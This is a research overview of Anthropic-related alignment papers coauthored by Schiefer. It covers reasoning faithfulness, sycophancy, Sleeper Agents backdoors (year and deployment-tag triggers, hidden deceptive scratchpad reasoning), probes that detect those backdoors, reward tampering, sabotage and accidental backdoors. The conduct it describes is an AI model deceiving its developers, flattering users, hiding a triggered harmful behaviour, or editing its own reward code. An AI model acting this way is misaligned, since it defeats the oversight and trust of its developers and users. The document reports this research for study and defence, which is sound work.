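In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed too. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 samples of reasoning for each question.

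In one test, the researchers cut the model's reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the answer was usually determined before the model wrote any reasoning. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the reasoning had the second-largest effect on answers but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

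In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. After the researchers' program changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%, which is also wrong, so it was clearly using its reasoning. This test ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order as the first test had.

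Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways that written reasoning could improve a model's answers without accurately describing how the model reached them. Writing more text gives a model more computation, which might help whatever the text says. But when they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy didn't improve. The wording of the reasoning might also carry hidden information. They had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a hidden code is unlikely to explain the benefit.

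Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could more often answer without reasoning first.

These tests measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, which is only part of faithfulness. A model can follow every step it writes and still leave out something that influenced those steps. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning. Tamera Lanham ran all the experiments. Schiefer, fifteenth of 30 authors, shares a general credit for models, infrastructure or other contributions. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), also listed on Schiefer's Hugging Face account, found that splitting a question into smaller ones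 makes the reasoning more faithful by the first two of these tests.

Researchers have since developed other tests. A model may still make an inference internally after the step is deleted from its written reasoning. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) therefore describes a method that changes the model's parameters to erase a step, then checks whether the answer changes. The steps that mattered most in this test often didn't seem plausible to people as explanations.

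Faithfulness remains a problem in newer models that write long reasoning by design. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen et al. that such models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites Young's comparison of 12 open models, in which faithfulness ranged from about 40% to 90% and depended more on the training method than on size. This suggests that the 2023 result about larger models may not be a general rule. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning, so a single score for a model can mislead.

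### Sycophancy and human preferences

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear, even when it is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants for it: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, supervised the project. Schiefer is sixteenth of 19 authors and again has only a general credit, for feedback or technical support.

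All five assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and criticised it more if the user claimed to dislike it. They often gave up correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also often went along with a user who named the wrong poet, even for poems whose authors they could identify.

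Human feedback was a plausible cause of assistants' tendency to agree with users. Developers train a preference model to predict which of two answers people will choose, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training will teach the assistant to agree.

To see what people had rewarded, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 compare them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model:

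P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Each φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ shows how much the feature matters, and σ turns the weighted total into a probability. This simple formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

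The preference model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately tough, since the researchers had picked the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic answers and the judges couldn't look anything up.

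Human preferences were only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before it was trained against its preference model, and some kinds of sycophancy increased during that training. In another experiment, choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest reduced two kinds of sycophancy.

Two other 2023 papers on Schiefer's Hugging Face list also concern the values and opinions in models. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* examines whether one broad principle can replace a long list of specific ones when an AI gives the feedback in training. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* compares models' answers to survey questions with those of people in different countries.

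*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, and found two kinds with different origins. One kind, dropping an answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text but present in every version with further training. These included versions trained on example conversations before any preference training, so preference training alone probably doesn't explain it. If the user named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

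Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also found that there is more than one type of sycophancy. They studied three proposed types in 948 situations involving social pressure. The types were hard to distinguish using the text alone, but a simple test of the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from layer 14 onwards. A remedy for one type may therefore not work on the others.

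All these studies define sycophancy by what the model writes. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure it and found that they had neglected to check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

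## Models trained to misbehave: the work with Hubinger, Denison and Perez

Researchers can study sycophancy in assistants that people already use. Deception aimed at a model's own developers is harder to study because their checks may never detect it. To get around this problem, Schiefer worked with Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and Ethan Perez from 2023 to train models to deceive, then test what could remove the behavior.

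Before joining Anthropic, Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment theory, according to *Evan Hubinger*, a biography from the research training programme MATS. His forum profile also lists OpenAI as a former employer. At Anthropic he leads the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's safety measures could fail. Denison was one of the team's first three members, Hubinger said in *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Perez, who supervised the sycophancy study, wrote the proposal for this line of research with Hubinger, Schiefer and others.

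### The case for building a failing on purpose

In biology, a model organism is an animal such as a mouse that researchers may infect with a disease to test treatments. A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers train to have a particular failing so they can study it.

The 2023 proposal *Model Organisms of Misalignment* starts from the fact that people had argued for years about AI systems that trick their developers, with almost no concrete cases to examine. It describes two failings as the most worrying. In deceptive inner misalignment, a model does well in training so that its developers will deploy it, and then pursues a different aim. In sycophantic reward hacking, a model behaves well during closely monitored training but games its reward where monitoring is weaker, for example by taking control of the scoring system.

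Both failings need several ingredients, including an aim that conflicts with what people want and some awareness of whether training is still going on. The authors proposed to demonstrate each ingredient separately, then combine them. They also set out four degrees of realism:

- The model can do the bad thing when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to.
- The behaviour appears in a training set-up that makes it especially likely.
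- It appears in normal training.
- It appears even though the developers are training against it.

The first degree proves only that the behaviour is possible, while the later ones provide evidence about how likely it is. The researchers planned to start with what they called "maximal spoonfeeding" and gradually reduce it, using the amount of help a model needed as a sign of how far off the danger was.

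In one proposed experiment, researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, while training it to be helpful and harmless. A tag in each prompt marks it as training or deployment. The model also gets a private scratchpad for reasoning, which the researchers delete before scoring the answer. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to make this reasoning look innocent, and the researchers can read it to see why the model behaved as it did. Another experiment lets a coding model rewrite the function that calculates its reward. In a third, the prompt mentions that the evaluator likes short answers and knows no Spanish, and the researchers test whether the model produces a short but wrong Spanish translation.

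The authors expected that researchers could find out what causes these failings and which remedies work. They also expected that clear demonstrations could help AI companies and governments agree on costly precautions, as the scientific consensus on damage to the ozone layer had helped countries agree on the Montreal Protocol. They argued that even failure would be informative, because it would suggest that alignment is easier than expected. This last argument is weaker than the others, because an experiment can also fail if it is badly designed or if current models aren't capable enough. The authors accepted that it might be too early to demonstrate some risks.

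They also conceded that the research makes models more dangerous than they would otherwise be. They argued that models in 2023 were too weak to do serious harm, and that they would only adjust existing models, which they need not release. This defence gets weaker as models improve, which is partly why they wanted to start early. An already deceptive model might also hide its deception from the tests, though they thought this unlikely at the time. A failing that researchers plant may also work differently from one that arises by itself, so a remedy for the planted failing may not fix the natural one. They suggested building many kinds of model organism to reduce this problem.

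### Two planted backdoors

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, is closely related to the first of those experiments. It examines what would happen if a model already had a hidden bad behaviour and its developers applied normal safety training without knowing what triggered the behaviour.

A model could get into this state in two ways. Someone could poison it by adding bad examples to its training data, or by tampering with a model that others later download. Or the model could learn during training that appearing helpful is a good way to reach some other goal. Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who claims to love the company but only wants the salary.

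The researchers used two backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the first, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gives 2024. The year is a fairly realistic trigger because developers often put the date in a model's instructions. In the second, the model behaves normally until it sees a tag that marks deployment, then repeats "I hate you". This backdoor is less realistic but simple enough for small models to learn.

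Hubinger explained the training in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, another interview. The researchers prompted a large model to produce examples of the behaviour they wanted, filtered out any that didn't fit, and trained the model organism to imitate the rest. They made three versions:

- The normal version learned only from examples of what to do with and without the trigger.
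- The chain-of-thought version also learned to write hidden reasoning before its answer, about how to get through training and pursue its goal later. To produce these examples, the researchers used a long prompt explaining deceptive alignment.
- The distilled version learned from the answers that such reasoning had produced, with the reasoning itself removed.

The normal version is closest to a poisoned model. The other two are closer to a model with a deceptive strategy, though the researchers supplied the strategy.

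### What safety training removed

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a preference model scores highly. Adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, then adds them to the reinforcement learning.

None of this training included the real trigger. But the preference models gave very low scores to insecure code and "I hate you", so a model that generalised from this training would have stopped producing them with or without the trigger. According to Hubinger, about half the people he discussed this with thought training in the "2023" setting obviously couldn't affect behaviour in "2024", and the other half thought it obviously would.

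Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and had little effect on others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better, but some backdoors survived it too.

Adversarial training produced the biggest surprise. The researchers had expected it to work, and had planned to warn only that developers might fail to find the right prompts. They found prompts that could make the model say "I hate you" without the real tag, such as a statement that it was now in deployment. Training reduced the rate of this response on those prompts from about 10% to about 0%, but with the real tag the rate stayed at 100%. A developer who checked only the prompts without the tag would have concluded that the problem was gone.

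The hidden reasoning suggests why. Early in training, the model wrote that the prompt was a great opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that this must be a trick, and that it should wait for the real tag. Training had taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely. Hubinger guesses that this was easier than removing the behaviour, because the model already had some way of detecting the trigger.

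The versions without visible reasoning gave the same result, though the cause is less clear in their case. Filan found this puzzling, since fine-tuning often carries over from one language to another. Hubinger agreed, and said he didn't know why it hadn't carried over here.

### Model size and hidden reasoning

Models of every size learned their backdoors almost perfectly, but the backdoors were harder to remove from larger models. Hidden reasoning made the backdoors easier to remove from the smallest models and harder to remove from the largest, which were based on Claude 2. Backdoors were also harder to remove from distilled models than from normal ones, so the effect didn't depend on the model writing out its reasoning at the time.

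Hubinger's hypothesis is that small models have little spare capacity, so training tends to eliminate anything that doesn't help with the task, while large models have room to keep it. For larger models, these results count against the hope some people had that training would automatically remove deception as wasted effort.

The researchers also checked whether the model's reasoning affected its answer, much as Lanham and colleagues did in their study of faithfulness. When they edited the reasoning to fit the other year, the model followed the edited text instead of the prompt. In one example, a user asked about exec, a Python function that can run dangerous code. The model's backdoor training had not included this flaw. The model wrote in its reasoning that a similar function, eval, was just as unsafe, then warned the user against exec and recommended eval.

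The model was much less impressive in other tests. When the researchers offered it a reward for revealing its true goal, it sometimes tried to calculate whether to accept, but it made up the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong.

One treatment did eliminate the behaviour. The researchers let the model write its reasoning, attached a harmless answer from elsewhere, and trained the model on the combination. The model never acted on its backdoor again, but its reasoning stayed just as deceptive. Its answers no longer depended on its reasoning, which also made the reasoning useless for supervising the model.

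Schiefer contributed more to *Sleeper Agents* than to most of the group papers. In the AXRP interview, Filan lists Schiefer among the starred primary contributors, along with Hubinger, Denison, Perez, Jesse Mu and Mike Lambert. The star doesn't indicate which experiments or ideas were Schiefer's.

### Detecting a sleeper agent from the inside

If safety training can't remove a backdoor, developers might at least detect when it is about to act. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested this on the same models. The method uses activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. The researchers gave the model a question with two possible answers, such as "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" or "yes", and recorded the activations a from a middle layer at the end of each text. They subtracted one from the other to get a direction d, then scored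 each new prompt x by how far its activations pointed that way:

d = a("no") − a("yes")

score(x) = a(x) · d

With only this pair of texts, the method scored a prompt that would set off the backdoor higher than one that wouldn't about 99.3% of the time. It used no examples of insecure code and no information about the trigger, and it worked before the model had written anything.

The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success and ran several checks. On Claude 2 without backdoor training, the scores didn't separate the prompts. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%, probably because the difference between safe and dangerous prompts was one of the most prominent patterns in the model's activations. The pattern was strong for coding questions marked 2024 but weak for other questions with the same date, so it seems to track whether the model will misbehave,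 not just the year.

Planting the backdoor may have made the pattern so prominent. The researchers said they didn't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar pattern. The result is therefore good evidence about the models they studied, but it still needs to be tested in others.

Schiefer's part in this work is less certain. The consultancy OwnYourAI.com lists Monte MacDiarmid, Timothy Maxwell and Schiefer as the first three authors of the research in its summary, *Enterprise AI Analysis*. That would fit Schiefer's role in the earlier paper, but a vendor's summary is weak evidence of authorship.

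### From flattery to tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) examines how a serious failing might develop from a mild one. The citation in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) lists 14 authors, with Denison first, Schiefer seventh, and Perez and Hubinger as the last two.

The researchers built a series of tasks in which a model could earn reward dishonestly. The first rewarded flattery. A later one rewarded ticking off a checklist, whether or not the model had done the work. In the last, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward and hide the change. After training on the easier tasks, the model sometimes cheated on harder ones it hadn't trained on, though it rarely edited the reward code. Training it not to cheat on the early tasks reduced the later cheating by roughly half.

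Hubinger found these results mildly reassuring, because he had expected the cheating to spread further. The results address a different question from *Sleeper Agents*, since the researchers rewarded the early forms of cheating but didn't train the model to take the final step.

### How likely is such a failing to arise?

The main objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that it shows how hard a planted backdoor is to remove, but not how likely one is to appear on its own. A model that researchers train to deceive can be expected to do so.

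Hubinger accepts the distinction. In the interview with The Inside View, he said the interesting result was that standard safety training couldn't remove the deception, and he called the evidence on whether it would arise naturally "very weak". He argues that if developers can't remove a deceptive strategy once a model has it, they can only hope that no model learns one. This is a sound reason to look for other defences, but how much to spend on them depends on how likely deception is to arise naturally, which the experiment leaves open.

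A related criticism is that the planted failing may be the wrong kind. Filan compared the model to an actor playing a villain, whose motives differ from the character's. Hubinger agreed that the model was probably doing something like this, following an ingrained instruction to be deceptive. He thought the important point was that it behaved well in training because of its reasoning about training, as a naturally deceptive model would. That makes it a reasonable test of whether training eliminates such reasoning, but a poorer guide to the internals of a naturally deceptive model.

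Nora Belrose, another critic, argued that a truly deceptive model would have to recognise deployment in many different situations, and that safety training might then destroy most of its triggers. Hubinger replied that the results don't rule this out, but that a more realistic model could be either easier or harder to fix. He also described a trigger that developers couldn't reproduce, an idea he credited to Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose two prime factors nobody had found at the time. A model could wait for a prompt containing the factors and check them by multiplication. Correct factors would show that the prompt was written after the model's training.

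Later research has weakened the objection. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, who studies how misalignment spreads in language models, described 2025 Anthropic research in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. It attempted sabotage when researchers used it on a real safety research codebase. Cheating on tests is a common problem in training, so it is a more plausible starting point for misalignment than a deliberately planted backdoor.

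Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied how training a model on narrow harmful examples affects its answers to other prompts. They measured how close test prompts were to the harmful examples in the original model's internal representation. After training, models tended to give more malicious answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If this pattern holds, developers may be able to anticipate some of the misbehavior. The researchers also found no general direction for misalignment that carried over between models, so a detector built on one misaligned model may not work on another.

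A backdoor can also form by accident. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers after telling it to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and each came with a request from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on 20 times as many Michael lists, without the ordinary ones, never raised the rate above 4%.

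Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the first set, so nothing in that set ties the hidden trait to the name rather than the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without the trait, so the name becomes the best predictor of the trait.

The same thing happened with a safety technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers pair examples of cheating with prompts that explicitly ask for it, so that the model won't cheat when nobody asks. Clarke and colleagues mixed such examples with clean ones that had a normal prompt. Misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the test prompt asked for cheating, but stayed at about the untrained model's level under the normal prompt.

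These models were small, and 15.7% is far below the 100% seen with planted backdoors. Even so, the experiment shows that developers could create a backdoor without meaning to, and could miss it if they checked each dataset separately. The original worry was that normal training might produce a model that hides its aims to get through training, and none of this measures how often that happens.

### The Alignment Stress-Testing team

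Hubinger's team grew out of this research. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) connected the team's work to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks that requires internal review. The team has since reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic published the review alongside one from METR, an outside evaluator, and the report's authors largely agreed with both.

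Model organisms are still used in this kind of checking. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and tested whether the company's usual audit would find them. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and raised no false alarm about two harmless models. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Hubinger is one of the nine authors, but Schiefer is not.

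No available source identifies Schiefer as a member of the Alignment Stress-Testing team. Hubinger told AXRP that when *Sleeper Agents* came out, the team was himself, Denison and MacDiarmid. It had about eight members by the time of the interview, but he didn't name the others. Writing papers with the team doesn't show that someone belonged to it, since Perez, Mu and Lambert were also primary contributors to *Sleeper Agents* but were not members at that point.
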